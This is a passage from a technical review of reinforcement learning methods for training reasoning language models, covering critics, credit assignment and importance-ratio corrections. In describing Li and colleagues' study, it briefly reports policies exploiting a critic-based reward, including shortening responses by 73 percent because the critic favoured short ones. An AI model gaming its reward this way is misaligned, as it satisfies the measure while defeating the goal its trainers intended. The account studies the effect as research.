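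With the 1.1B model on MATH, increasing the number of continuations per prefix from one to three to nine raised accuracy and reduced the total training time needed to reach a given accuracy. A single continuation worked fairly well, although in the two-token example it is noisier than uniform credit.

Kazemnejad and colleagues measured the accuracy of PPO's critic against reference values computed from 256 continuations per prefix, which gives a standard error of 0.03 or less. For the 7B model on MATH, the share of critic predictions within 0.05 of the reference started low and rose to 65 percent. Averages of nine continuations were that close 70 to 90 percent of the time throughout training. The critic also often gave high values to prefixes from which the model almost never succeeded.

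A second test measured how well the critic could tell good steps from bad ones, which matters most for assigning credit. The researchers sampled five next steps from the same prefix and checked whether the critic gave the highest value to the best one. Random guessing would be right 20 percent of the time, and the critic did barely better for most of training. Its errors also grew toward the end of a response. The researchers suspect that it had memorized typical openings and generalized poorly to later steps, which vary more.

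On a sample of MATH problems, the typical step barely changed the probability of a right answer. In one response, a single step supplied the key idea, and after it the model always finished correctly. If only a few steps matter, uniform credit goes mostly to text that had little effect, so accurate values could improve training more. But the critic then has to detect a few large changes in the probability of success among many negligible ones.

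### Recognizing hard problems versus ranking attempts

The critic that ranked steps so poorly scored well on the usual measure, explained variance. Its explained variance, 1 − Var(R − V̂)/Var(R), was between 0.7 and 0.9, where 1 is a perfect fit. An example shows how both results can hold.

Suppose a model gets an easy problem right in nine of ten attempts and a hard problem right in one of ten. A critic predicts 0.9 for every attempt at the easy problem and 0.1 for every attempt at the hard one, whatever the model has written. The variance of its errors is 0.09 and the variance of the scores (1 for right, 0 for wrong) is 0.25, so its explained variance is 0.64. If we draw one right and one wrong response at random from the twenty, the critic gives the right one a higher value 90 percent of the time, counting ties as half. This probability is called the AUC. But if both responses are attempts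 at the same problem, the AUC is 0.5, the same as guessing.

A critic that predicts the prompt's value, V(x), at every prefix provides nothing that a method treating the whole response as one action couldn't use. With λ = 1, every token gets the same credit, R(x, y) − V(x), where V(x) is a good baseline for the prompt. With λ = 0, only the last token gets credit.

In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of AUC at different points in a response. Their critic had learned from 563,200 graded responses during a long PPO run with Qwen3-4B. They gave it the beginnings of 1,024 responses to 128 math problems and compared its predictions with the final scores. For 46 of the problems, the attempts included both right and wrong answers.

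| Tokens seen | AUC, all problems together | AUC within a problem | Within a problem, unfinished responses only | Responses already finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.958 | 0.526 | 0.521 | 0.3% |
| 1,024 | 0.967 | 0.600 | 0.603 | 0.4% |
| 2,048 | 0.967 | 0.647 | 0.645 | 14% |
| 3,072 | 0.969 | 0.735 | 0.700 | 40% |
| 4,096 | 0.976 | 0.836 | 0.844 | 62% |
| 5,120 | 0.979 | 0.843 | 0.885 | 76% |

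After 256 tokens of a response, the critic could predict success very well across problems, because its predictions reflected how hard each problem was. Differences between problems accounted for 99.6 percent of the variation in its predictions. It could not yet predict which attempt at a given problem would succeed. That ability appeared gradually and was substantial by 4,096 tokens, even for responses that had not reached an answer. The late figures for unfinished responses come from only 30 problems at 4,096 tokens and 12 at 5,120.

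An AUC near 0.5 at 256 tokens may mean that the critic is bad, or that nothing decisive has happened yet. In the second case, all attempts have about the same chance of success, and even exact values would rank them poorly. To separate the two explanations, Chen and colleagues froze a Qwen2.5-1.5B model, trained a critic on its responses with λ = 1, and tested the critic on about 5,000 prefixes. They obtained a reference value for each prefix from 20 continuations.

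On problems the critic had not seen, its average error was 0.161, compared with 0.164 for a baseline that ignored the prefix and used the average score of 40 responses to the same problem. Even on problems from its training data, the critic's error only fell to 0.152, and its predictions were nearly identical to the group averages. Part of each error is noise in the reference values. But in a later test, averages over a few continuations came much closer to the reference values, so the critic was missing real differences.

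Li and colleagues' critic may have been better at distinguishing correct from incorrect responses because it had more training. When they scored complete responses with successive versions of the critic, the AUC within a problem rose from 0.765 after 100 training steps to 0.842 after 900. Judging responses by length alone, with shorter ones presumed correct, gave an AUC of 0.583.

### Training a more accurate critic

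In *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) investigated why training with a critic fails. They trained a 1.5B reasoning model on 1,460 math problems it could already solve. A sound method should reach a reward of nearly 1 on such a small set, so failure suggests a problem with the optimization. They started with an ordinary PPO implementation and made six changes one at a time.

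The first change was to the policy update. PPO's clipping limits the ratio between a token's new and old probabilities, so a rise from 0.001 to 0.002 exceeds the limit even though the absolute change is tiny. With this rule, the reward rose and then collapsed. DPPO, which limits the difference between the probabilities instead, kept training stable at λ = 1. Training became unstable again at λ = 0.99, where the critic's errors affect the credit each token receives, and the researchers used this setting to test the next changes.

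They then restricted the critic's predictions to the range of possible scores. An ordinary output layer can produce any number z, even when every score is 0 or 1. For such scores, they used

V̂(s_t) = 1/2 + arctan(z)/π

which always lies between 0 and 1. Without this bound, the critic predicted values well outside the range.

The third change was to train the critic only on the final score. When the target was built partly from the critic's own predictions, explained variance quickly approached 1, but training remained unstable. This result is a reason to distrust high explained variance when a paper doesn't state the critic's target.

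Next, they stopped normalizing advantages. Many PPO implementations subtract the batch's average advantage and divide by its standard deviation. Once the model solves nearly every problem, the remaining advantages should be small, and so should the updates. But if the standard deviation has fallen to 0.01, dividing by it makes the remaining noise a hundred times larger. Subtracting the average can also turn a small positive advantage into a negative one.

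The fifth change was to show the critic the reference answer, which the policy never sees. Le Critique, discussed in a later section, also gives its critic extra information. The prompt already determines the answer, so the exact values stay the same, but the critic no longer has to solve the problem to notice a mistake. In the small test, the policy learned faster, but its accuracy on AIME, a US high-school math competition not included in the training data, peaked earlier and then declined. On a set of 40,300 problems, showing the critic the answer improved both learning speed and AIME accuracy.

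The last change was to adapt λ to the response's length, as VAPO does:

λ = 1 − 1/(αT)

With α = 0.4, the final score has a weight of about 0.08 in the first token's credit, whatever the response's length. The model learned the training problems fastest with a fixed λ of 0.99, but its AIME accuracy fell after an early peak. With λ = 1, accuracy did not fall, but learning was slower. The adaptive version was the best compromise. These runs differ only in how much the credit relies on later predictions, so they provide some evidence that token-level values speed up learning, at least for a small model on a small set of problems.

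Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *S3AC*, found a problem with critics' initial training data. With a 35B model, only 5.0 percent of the initial policy's responses longer than 24,000 tokens were correct, compared with 61.8 percent late in training. A critic that has seen only the initial policy's responses can easily learn that long responses fail, just before the policy learns to write long ones that succeed. Shen and colleagues therefore trained the critic on responses from policies of different strengths. It predicted scores better early in the run, and the policy reached higher accuracy. The two versions also used different amounts of data, so the variety of policies may not explain all of the improvement.

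Researchers may also have blamed critics for failures that the optimizer caused. Li and colleagues reviewed 74 of their own runs of PPO and related methods. When they made several updates on each batch of responses, 23 of 29 runs failed because the policy's output either stopped varying or became increasingly random. With one update per batch, 8 of 45 failed, and none of the 25 runs with 1,024 responses per batch did. The runs also differed in starting model, length cap and reward, so this is not a controlled experiment. The results also don't show how often GRPO would fail with the same settings. But they weaken the argument that an unstable PPO run proves critics are unsuitable for long reasoning.

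### Critics against group baselines

Qi and colleagues compared their full method, which uses a critic, with Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO. Dr. GRPO sampled 16 responses to each prompt. The critic method sampled one response per prompt but used 16 times as many prompts, so both methods used the same number of responses. The critic method did better with the 1.5B model on the 40,300 problems. It also did better with the 30B model Qwen3-30B-A3B, and the two methods did about equally well with the base version of that model. On open-ended prompts, where another model graded the responses against a rubric, the critic method learned faster, but Dr. GRPO eventually reached a similar score.

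An older kind of critic did worse than the new one throughout, although it also had adaptive λ and learned from final scores. Its predictions were unbounded, and it kept the normalization. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, its AIME accuracy stopped improving after the first 100 steps. A negative result from one version of PPO is therefore weak evidence about critics in general.

The comparison with Dr. GRPO has a different weakness. A batch with 16 times as many prompts is more varied, which may help by itself. A critic that can estimate V(x) makes such a batch possible, even if it can't rank two attempts at the same problem. The result is therefore good evidence for having a critic but weaker evidence for token-level values.

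Shen and colleagues remove this difference in part of their study by having both methods sample groups of responses to the same prompt. The group average then provides a baseline for the prompt, so the critic can contribute only through its predictions within the response. They compare against GRPO-X, which is GRPO with several recent improvements, and also test training with one response per prompt. The table gives average accuracy in percent on each model's benchmarks.

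| Model | GRPO-X, groups | S3AC, groups | Best method without a critic, one response | S3AC, one response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 42.7 | 43.3 | 40.4 | 43.0 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 29.5 | 31.4 | 30.4 | 29.8 |
| Intern-S2-Preview-35B | 76.4 | 80.5 | 70.4 | 80.9 |
| Intern-S2-397B | 85.1 | 87.3 | – | – |

With groups of responses per prompt, the critic raised the average score for all four models. Scores were higher with the critic on all seven benchmarks at 35B and on all five at 397B. With one response per prompt, the methods without a critic used the batch average as their baseline, which ignores how hard each problem is. At 35B, those methods improved at first and then got worse, while S3AC kept most of its gains.

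Some of the improvement comes from prompt selection rather than credit assignment. For every model except the largest, S3AC also used the critic to choose prompts of medium difficulty. With random prompts instead, the 35B model in the group setting scored 79.0 and kept about 2.6 points of its 4.1-point lead. On the 397B model, S3AC led by 2.2 points without this selection. Each S3AC update took 27 to 40 percent more time than a GRPO-X update, and Shen and colleagues did not systematically repeat the runs with different random seeds. Still, these results are the best evidence so far that values within the response help large models.

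Li and colleagues' study includes a smaller comparison that suggests the opposite. It mainly tested whether a frozen critic could replace the checker as the source of rewards. In the main version, a response earned 1 if the critic's last prediction, corrected for length, passed a threshold. After 300 steps, average accuracy on four tests was 41.1 percent with the critic's rewards and 41.8 percent with the checker's, both small gains over the starting model's 40.0 percent. The correction and the threshold were both necessary. When the raw prediction was the reward, the policy's responses became 73 percent shorter within 100 steps because the critic scored short ones higher.

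Two further runs used the length-corrected prediction as the reward, without the threshold. One used the critic's value of each prefix as the baseline, and the other used the group average. The critic version's best AIME 2026 score was 29.2 percent and the group version's was 28.3 percent, a difference of less than one problem out of 30. The group version reached its best average over two tests after 5.5 hours, and the critic version after 16.3 hours. Both runs then deteriorated as the policy exploited the reward. The prefix values brought no clear benefit, though each version was run only once and with a flawed reward.

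### Credit for longer pieces of text

Values within a response can be useful even if they aren't accurate for every token. In *Trust the Critic More*, Wen, Bailey and colleagues (2026) assign credit to chunks of up to 10,000 tokens, in responses that can run to 50,000. They cut an earlier response at a random point and sample 16 chunks that continue from there. The critic scores the end of each chunk, and the chunk's credit is its score minus the average score of the 16. The policy can learn from these credits before any of the 16 responses is complete.

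The critic is the language model itself, which reads the problem, the partial response and, if one exists, an earlier correct solution, and outputs a number between 0 and 1. The method uses the critic only for problems on which it has recently been accurate and the model has found at least one correct solution. On other problems, the model generates each continuation to the end, and the continuation receives a real score.

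The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on about 5,200 olympiad proof problems and tested it on 60 others, with another language model grading the proofs. The chunk method passed GRPO's best score of 18.5 percent using 2.5 times less computation to generate text, and eventually reached 20.6 percent. A control that also started from cut responses, but always continued to the end and used real scores, needed far more computation than the chunk method, so the resets alone do not explain the advantage. These comparisons count only the computation used to generate text, though in the main run it closely tracked total GPU time.

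Shorter chunks made the method worse. With 2,000 tokens per chunk, the score was about the same up to step 50, peaked at 16.6 percent at step 100, and dropped to 13.6 percent by step 120. Trusting the critic on every problem as soon as its average error was low also lowered the score, to 13.1 percent at step 40, compared with 15.3 percent when the researchers checked the critic problem by problem.

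The size of the critic's errors suggests why. At step 80, Wen and colleagues took one prefix from each of 256 problems and generated 16 complete continuations. The critic's prediction for the prefix missed their average final score by 0.211. A typical token in a 1,000-token response has an advantage of at most about 0.016, as calculated in the earlier section. Errors at neighboring prefixes partly cancel, but when they are this large, the remainder can easily exceed the effect of one token. A chunk of 10,000 tokens can change the chance of success much more than one token can.

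Wen and colleagues got a better estimate, with an error of 0.065, by averaging 16 values from the ends of the chunks. Each value was the critic's score after 10,000 more tokens, or the real final score if the response had already ended. Some of the improvement is automatic, because a response that ended within the chunk contributes the same score to the estimate and to the average it is compared with. The rest comes from averaging out errors and giving the critic more text to judge.

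*Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) describes SRPO, a method that uses no value estimates. When a response fails, SRPO asks the model to find its first wrong step, then samples four new endings from just before that step. It also samples four responses from the prompt as usual. Each set of four has its own group baseline, and the new endings change only the probabilities of the tokens after the reset.

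A theorem in the paper supports choosing the reset point carefully. Let p be the probability that a randomly chosen point in the reasoning is one where a different step would help substantially. For one update of an idealized algorithm, resetting only to such points multiplies the required number of samples by p² and the guaranteed improvement by 1/p. If one point in ten is worth revisiting, the algorithm needs 100 times fewer samples and the guaranteed improvement is 10 times larger. This fits the finding that most steps in a solution hardly matter, but it assumes a reliable way to identify the useful points.

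The experiments trained Qwen2.5-14B and OLMo-3-7B on 400 olympiad problems, with eight responses per prompt for each method and three random seeds. SRPO had the best result on 7 of 10 tests with Qwen and 6 of 10 with OLMo. Resets to random steps did about as well as GRPO overall. But results varied widely between seeds. On physics questions, Qwen scored 45.5 percent with SRPO, 39.8 with random resets and 26.9 with GRPO, and the standard deviations for the two reset methods were 11.8 and 13.0 points, respectively.

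It is also unclear what the models learned. On olympiad problems like those in training, Qwen scored 26.0 percent before training, 25.0 after GRPO and 25.5 after SRPO. Since SRPO didn't improve Qwen's score on these problems, the gains in physics probably didn't come from assigning credit to mathematical steps more accurately.

A programming experiment gave a clearer result. With 383 training problems, SRPO reached the same pass rates two to three times faster than GRPO or random resets. The evaluation used the same problems with different unit tests, so it doesn't measure performance on new problems. Samanta and colleagues also had a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, mark where the programs' reasoning failed. About half of SRPO's resets came at or before this point, and half came after it. At least one of the four new endings succeeded for 28.7 percent of the earlier resets and 16.3 percent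 of the late ones.

### Better values without a critic

Chen and colleagues estimate prefix values from responses that the algorithm already samples. Their simpler method, Numca, is for mathematics. It treats two partial solutions as the same state if they have produced the same set of numbers, and averages the final scores of all the responses that reached that state. The more general method, Hista, uses the language model's internal activations to find the most similar prefixes among the responses to a prompt. It then averages the final scores of the responses containing those prefixes, giving closer matches more weight.

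The table shows the average error for prefixes written by Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Apart from the last row, each estimate draws on 40 responses per problem.

| Estimate | Math with many numbers | General math | Science | General questions | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group average | 0.175 | 0.208 | 0.215 | 0.202 | 0.157 |
| PPO's critic, on problems it trained on | 0.159 | 0.187 | 0.198 | 0.185 | 0.144 |
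| Numca | 0.132 | 0.194 | 0.217 | 0.200 | 0.154 |
| Hista | 0.142 | 0.145 | 0.173 | 0.157 | 0.119 |
| Two fresh continuations | 0.133 | 0.160 | 0.188 | 0.139 | 0.113 |

Among the methods that don't sample continuations, Numca was the best in subjects where numbers mark progress, but it did no better than the group average in science. Hista beat the critic in every subject and was about as accurate as sampling two continuations from each prefix, with almost no extra computation.

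The effect on training was much smaller than the effect on the estimates. Adding Hista to DAPO raised average accuracy on math benchmarks by 0.5 to 1.6 points for Qwen2.5 base models from 0.5B to 14B, and changed it by −0.4 to +2.3 points for Qwen3 models. With GSPO, which computes importance ratios for whole responses, Hista lowered the average by 0.2 points. Numca raised the average of a 1.5B math model from 54.1 to 55.5 percent. If accurate values are as important as their supporters believe, cutting the error by up to 30 percent should perhaps have raised accuracy more.

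One possible reason is that Numca's average includes the final score of the response it is evaluating. Once that response contains a set of numbers that no other response shares, its estimated value is its own score. Using this value as a baseline gives the tokens after that point no credit. It also makes the baseline depend on later tokens, so the proof that a baseline adds no bias doesn't apply.

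### A comparison that would settle the matter

Early experiments with small models left open whether the results would hold for large ones. S3AC's leads with groups were 0.6 and 1.9 points at 1.5 billion parameters, 4.1 at 35 billion and 2.2 at 397 billion. The benchmarks differ, but there is no sign that critics stop helping as models grow. The focus on mathematics, which has definite errors and checkable answers, is a bigger limitation. Much less evidence exists for tasks such as writing or giving advice, where it may be hard to say at which token a response went wrong.

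Few of the comparisons give both methods the same amount of computation. Some equalize the number of responses and others the number of updates, but neither count includes the extra computation a critic requires. Li and colleagues' frozen critic reduced a 300-step run from 388 GPU-hours to 281, but the PPO run that produced the critic had taken 939. It would take about nine later runs to save that much, although the PPO run also produced the model they started from.

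The most important gap in the evidence is that it does not separate a critic's estimate of how hard the prompt is from its estimate of how well the response is going so far. Only the second estimate requires treating tokens as actions. A direct test would train one critic and use it in two runs. One would subtract the critic's value of each prefix, V̂(s_t), from the final score, and the other would subtract its value of the prompt, V̂(x), at every position. The runs would otherwise be the same, including the prompts, the number of responses, the policy update and the computation. A further run with λ < 1 would show whether the later predictions are accurate enough to replace part of the final score.

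The test would also need a run with values estimated from many resets, to approximate a near-perfect critic. If that run did no better than the one that uses V̂(x) everywhere, treating the whole response as one action would lose little in practice. If it did much better but the run with the ordinary critic did not, token-level values would be worth having, but the ordinary critic would be estimating them too poorly to help. Each run would need several random seeds and its own tuned settings. Batch size should also vary, because at λ = 1 both baselines give the same average update and differ only in noise. Any gap between them should therefore shrink as the number of responses per update grows.

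## Token-level or response-level correction when the sampling and trained models differ

The policy gradient is an average over responses from the model being trained, π, but in practice the responses usually come from a slightly different model, μ. The importance ratio, now π/μ, corrects for the difference. Training can succeed or fail depending on whether the ratio is computed for each token or for the whole response.

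### Why the two models differ

The sampling and trained models differ partly because of delay. When a trainer makes several updates on one batch, the model has already changed by the later updates. In asynchronous training, sampling and updating run at the same time, so the trainer learns from responses that earlier versions of the model wrote. *Router Drift Control* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists both kinds of delay and a cause unrelated to learning, which is that separate programs handle sampling and training.

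Even with identical parameters, the sampling and training programs give the same token slightly different probabilities. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) traces part of the difference to rounding. Computers round after every addition, so the sum of many numbers depends on the order in which a program adds them, and that order can change with the number of prompts in the batch. The plain MDP assumes that the policy depends only on the prefix, but the real sampler's probabilities also depend on the software, the hardware and how busy the machine is.

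Most of the differences are tiny, but some are not. In one example with Qwen3-8B, the sampler continued "The problem states" with "that", while the training software ranked a colon and a line break highest. The largest gap in log-probability within a batch was sometimes close to 1, which means one probability was about 2.7 times the other.

Mixture-of-experts models are especially sensitive to differences between the sampling and trained models. They contain many subnetworks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token, so a small numerical difference can send a token to different experts. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, report that a single update to a 48-layer Qwen model changed about 10 percent of the experts it used for the same response. Jin and colleagues point out that the choice of experts can change without changing the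 token probabilities. If two experts produce the same output, the importance ratio is 1, but the update reaches different parameters.

Numerical mismatch can ruin training even when there is no delay between sampling and training. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* introduces VeXact, a sampler that matches the training software's probabilities exactly. The paper compares VeXact with a standard sampler, using the basic policy gradient and one update per batch. On the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B, training reward with the standard sampler rose to 0.574 and then fell to 0.255, while the reward with VeXact reached 0.753.

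### Two corrections

Let ρ_t be the importance ratio of token t:

ρ_t = π(y_t | s_t) / μ(y_t | s_t)

The ratio for the whole response is the product of its token ratios:

ρ(y) = π(y | x) / μ(y | x) = ρ_1 × ρ_2 × … × ρ_T

Multiplying each response's contribution by ρ(y) turns an average over μ's responses into an average over π's, because μ(y | x) cancels. This gives the exact policy gradient, provided that μ can generate every response that π can:

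∇J = E_μ[ ρ(y) R(x, y) ∇ log π(y | x) ]

The token-level correction instead gives each token only its own ratio:

∇Ĵ = E_μ[ Σ_t ρ_t R(x, y) ∇ log π(y_t | s_t) ]

Han and Hu show that this is the exact gradient of a different objective, the surrogate Ĵ. The ratio ρ_t corrects the choice of only one token, but μ generated the tokens before and after it. Ĵ sums, over all positions, how much the expected score would change if π generated the token at that position and μ generated all the others.

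In the two-token example, let μ be the original model, and suppose that training has raised the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.6 and the accuracy after A from 0.8 to 0.9, while the accuracy after B has stayed at 0.2. The trained model π then has an expected score of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62, compared with 0.5 for μ.

| Response | Probability under μ | First token's ratio | Second token's ratio | Response ratio |
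|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then right | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.125 | 1.35 |
| A, then wrong | 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| B, then right | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| B, then wrong | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |

Weighting μ's scores by the response ratio gives 0.4 × 1.35 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.62, which is exactly π's expected score. The token-level correction makes two errors. It values A at μ's success rate after A, 0.8, instead of π's 0.9. And when it updates the second token, it weights the prefix A by μ's frequency of 0.5 instead of π's 0.6.

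The exact correction can be extremely noisy, however. With a ratio of 1.001 for each of 10,000 tokens, the response ratio is about 22,000.

That case is extreme because all the ratios differ from 1 in the same direction. Token ratios average exactly 1 over μ's choices, so increases and decreases usually offset each other to some extent. Cai, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization*, calculate the noise assuming the logarithms of the token ratios are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The variance of a product of T ratios is then exp(Tσ²) − 1. For 10,000 tokens, that is 0.01 at σ = 0.001, about 54 at σ = 0.02 and about 8,100 at σ = 0.03. At the higher values of σ, a few responses with huge ratios dominate the update.

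### When the token-level correction is accurate enough

Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, describe the token-level correction as a first-order approximation of the exact one. Write each ratio as ρ_t = 1 + δ_t. If the δ_t are small,

ρ_1 × … × ρ_T ≈ 1 + δ_1 + … + δ_T

and using the gradient of this sum in place of the gradient of the product gives the token-level update. For "A, then right", the sum is 1.325 and the product 1.35. For 10,000 ratios of 1.001, the sum is 11 and the product 22,000. So in a long response it isn't enough for each difference to be small. The accumulated difference has to be small too.

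The same paper splits each token ratio into two factors. With π_old for the version of the model that generated the response, as the training software computes it,

π / μ = (π_old / μ) × (π / π_old)

The first factor is the numerical mismatch and the second is the effect of delay. Separating them is useful because they need different remedies. Clipping limits how far π moves from π_old, but it can't make two programs compute the same probabilities.

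Han and Hu identify another problem, in the surrogate Ĵ itself. For small steps, improving Ĵ makes the new model better than the sampler μ, but not necessarily better than the previous version of the trained model π. If numerical differences make μ perform worse than π, an update can produce a model that is better than μ but worse than π was before the update.

Zheng and colleagues tested the token-level correction on math problems with a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. They sampled with 8-bit numbers and trained with 16-bit ones to make the mismatch large. With one update per batch, the corrected version performed best, and training collapsed rapidly without the correction. Dividing by response length kept training stable but lowered performance. With several updates per batch, training also needed clipping and routing replay, which makes the model reuse expert choices recorded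 earlier. These experiments show that correcting for the mismatch matters, but none of the runs used response-level ratios, so they don't show that tokens are the better unit.

### Capping large ratios

Both corrections usually need a limit on extreme ratios. Truncation caps large ratios, and masking drops the tokens or responses that have them. Either method reduces noise but adds some bias. In the experiments in *Beyond Precision* (2026), such corrections sometimes delayed the collapse of training but didn't prevent it.

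The cap can vary by token. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Killian, 2026) finds that the mismatch between programs looks like a random shift in a token's log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), with about the same spread for likely and unlikely tokens. A shift of 0.5 raises a probability of 0.10 to about 0.155, a ratio of 1.55, but raises 0.99 only to 0.994, a ratio of 1.004. A ratio of 1.5 is therefore unremarkable for an uncertain token but impossible for one that the sampler gave a probability of 0.99, since the new probability would exceed 1. Killian's method caps the shift, so the cap on the ratio tightens as the token becomes more likely.

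Capping also interferes with the baseline, which relies on the average weighted gradient at each prefix being zero. Capped ratios generally make this average nonzero, and Han and Hu prove that a group baseline combined with capped token ratios is then generally biased. Score centering removes this bias by subtracting the average at each prefix, which can be computed because the vocabulary is finite. The corresponding average for capped response ratios can't be computed because it would run over every possible response, but Han and Hu show that it isn't needed with a group baseline.

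### GSPO's response-level ratio

Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), which Alibaba used to train its Qwen3 models, follows the principle that "the unit of optimization objective should match the unit of reward". Because the evaluator scores the whole response, Zheng and colleagues argue that the correction should also apply to the whole response. They also argue that importance sampling works by averaging over many samples, whereas GRPO samples only one token from each prefix, so its ratios add noise without correcting anything.

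The argument about sample size is weak, because one token per prefix is enough for an unbiased estimate. The averaging happens across many prefixes and responses, as in the basic policy gradient. The argument about units is inconclusive, since a single final score is compatible with separate credit for each token. A more practical argument is that changes in expert routing make individual token ratios fluctuate sharply, while the probability of the whole response is steadier.

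GSPO does not use the exact response ratio, which would explode. It takes the T-th root:

s(y) = ρ(y)^(1/T) = exp( (1/T) Σ_t log ρ_t )

This is the geometric mean of the token ratios, so it equals 1.001 in the example with 10,000 tokens. All tokens in the response share this weight, and clipping removes the whole response. In the experiments, GSPO's clipping range was 0.9997 to 1.0004, while GRPO's was 0.8 to 1.27. At a ratio of 1.001, GSPO would drop a correct answer from the update, while GRPO would clip none of its tokens.

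Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) object in *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* that the root is no longer an exact correction. In the two-token example, s(y) is 1.16 for "A, then right" and 0.89 for "B, then right". Weighting the scores by these values gives 0.55, about midway between 0.5 for μ and 0.62 for π.

The ratio corrects even less when responses are long. Any response inside GSPO's clipping range has a weight between 0.9997 and 1.0004, so the ratio mainly determines which responses are left out. This makes GSPO more like a filter on whole responses than like importance sampling. Cai and colleagues criticize this filter for discarding tokens whose own ratios were fine, and for keeping responses in which large changes in opposite directions cancel.

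The GSPO experiments used a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base with four updates per batch. For the same amount of computation, GSPO had a higher training reward than GRPO and better results on competition math and two programming benchmarks. The paper plots these results as curves and gives no final scores. GSPO also trained properly without routing replay, which GRPO needed. GSPO clipped about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO and still learned faster. Zheng and colleagues take this as evidence that token-level updates are noisy, but it could also mean that strict filtering is useful. The comparison changed the ratio and the clipping together, so it can't separate their effects.

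The paper also describes a variant, GSPO-token, in which the tokens in a response share one ratio but can have different advantages. GSPO can therefore apply correction per response while assigning credit per token. A later paper by the same team, *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, uses token ratios in its baseline algorithm.

### Correcting for the prefix

If each token is an action, the exact ratio for token t has to cover the whole path to it, because π may reach the prefix more or less often than μ does. There is only one path to each prefix, so the exact ratio is the cumulative product

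c_t = ρ_1 × ρ_2 × … × ρ_t

If the credit for token t does not depend on later tokens, including their ratios would only add noise, because those ratios average 1 whatever came before. Zhang and colleagues prove that c_t, combined with the true advantages of π, gives the exact policy gradient and varies less than the full response ratio. Treating tokens as actions therefore doesn't justify GRPO's single-token ratio, which is an approximation whether the action is a token or the whole response.

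In practice, CTPO does not meet the condition. Like GRPO, it gives every token the same advantage, which depends on all the later tokens through the final score. In the two-token example, c_1 is ρ_1, and the credit for A still reflects μ's success rate of 0.8 instead of π's 0.9. The cumulative ratio corrects for differences in how often π and μ reach a prefix, but not in how well they continue from it. Correcting both would take the full response ratio or an estimate of π's prefix values, such as one from a critic.

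The spread of log c_t grows roughly in proportion to √t, so CTPO widens its clipping range along the response, from about 0.98–1.05 at the first token to about 0.29–12 at token 2,500. On four math competitions, a 14B model averaged 58.8 percent with CTPO and 55.5 percent with GSPO. With a fixed clipping range, CTPO averaged 55.7 percent, so the new ratio alone gave almost no advantage over GSPO. The model could also run Python code over several turns, so these experiments were not strictly single-turn.

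Cai and colleagues derive the same product for their method TAPO but replace it with its geometric mean, c_t^(1/t). The geometric mean equals GSPO's ratio at the last token and is inexact for the same reason. The clipping range narrows along the response, from 0.8–1.2 at the first token to GSPO's range at the last. Training with the exact product was unstable and still collapsed after they removed extreme ratios. Their responses could be 20,000 tokens long, compared with 8,000 in the CTPO experiments, which lets the product grow larger.

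### Segments

*HISPO* (Lai-Dang and Shin, 2026) uses segments, a unit between the token and the response. It splits each response where the model was most uncertain about the next token, which may be where the reasoning branches. Each segment has its own ratio, the geometric mean of its token ratios, and clipping removes whole segments. Segments with higher average uncertainty get more weight in the update.

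With Qwen3-1.7B-Base, HISPO improved the estimated chance that at least one of eight attempts is right on all six math benchmarks. The average gain over the best of GRPO, DAPO and GSPO was 1.96 points, but the evidence for it is weak. When Lai-Dang and Shin sampled new answers from the chosen HISPO and GSPO models, HISPO led by an average of 1.31 points, with a 95 percent interval from −1.41 to +4.15, and by only 0.25 points in average accuracy. They had also used the same benchmarks to choose which version of each model to evaluate. HISPO's responses became longer than the others', and its weighting changed the credit as well as the ratio, so the gains may not come from the segments. Lai-Dang and Shin acknowledge that they have not isolated the cause.

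### Comparing and combining the units

The table gives average scores in percent from the two largest comparisons. RIPO is an earlier token-level method by some of TAPO's developers. DPPO, described above, is a token-level method that limits changes in probability instead of ratios.

| Method | Ratio | Math with Python, 4B | Math with Python, 14B | Math, 8B | Programming, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
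| GRPO | Token | 43.2 | 54.6 | 27.7 | 52.4 |
| DPPO | Token | – | – | 39.0 | 53.8 |
| RIPO | Token | – | – | 40.5 | 57.2 |
| GSPO | Response, geometric mean | 47.7 | 55.5 | 35.1 | 53.7 |
| CTPO | Prefix, product | 51.4 | 58.8 | – | – |
| TAPO | Prefix, geometric mean | – | – | 41.0 | 58.6 |

How a method limits large changes seems to matter at least as much as whether it applies the ratio to tokens or to whole responses. GSPO beat GRPO in all four settings, which seems to support treating the response as the action. But on math with the 8B model, the token-level methods in the table range from 27.7 to 40.5 percent, a wider spread than the gap between GRPO and GSPO. RIPO beat GSPO by 5.4 points and came within half a point of TAPO. Both comparisons come from papers that propose one of the methods, and Cai and colleagues ran the competing methods with their default settings.

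These results don't settle whether the action is a token or a whole response. The exact correction is a product of many ratios under both formulations, and every method that trains stably on long responses gives up some exactness to control the noise. The right compromise may differ between mixture-of-experts models, whose token ratios fluctuate, and dense models, which have no router.

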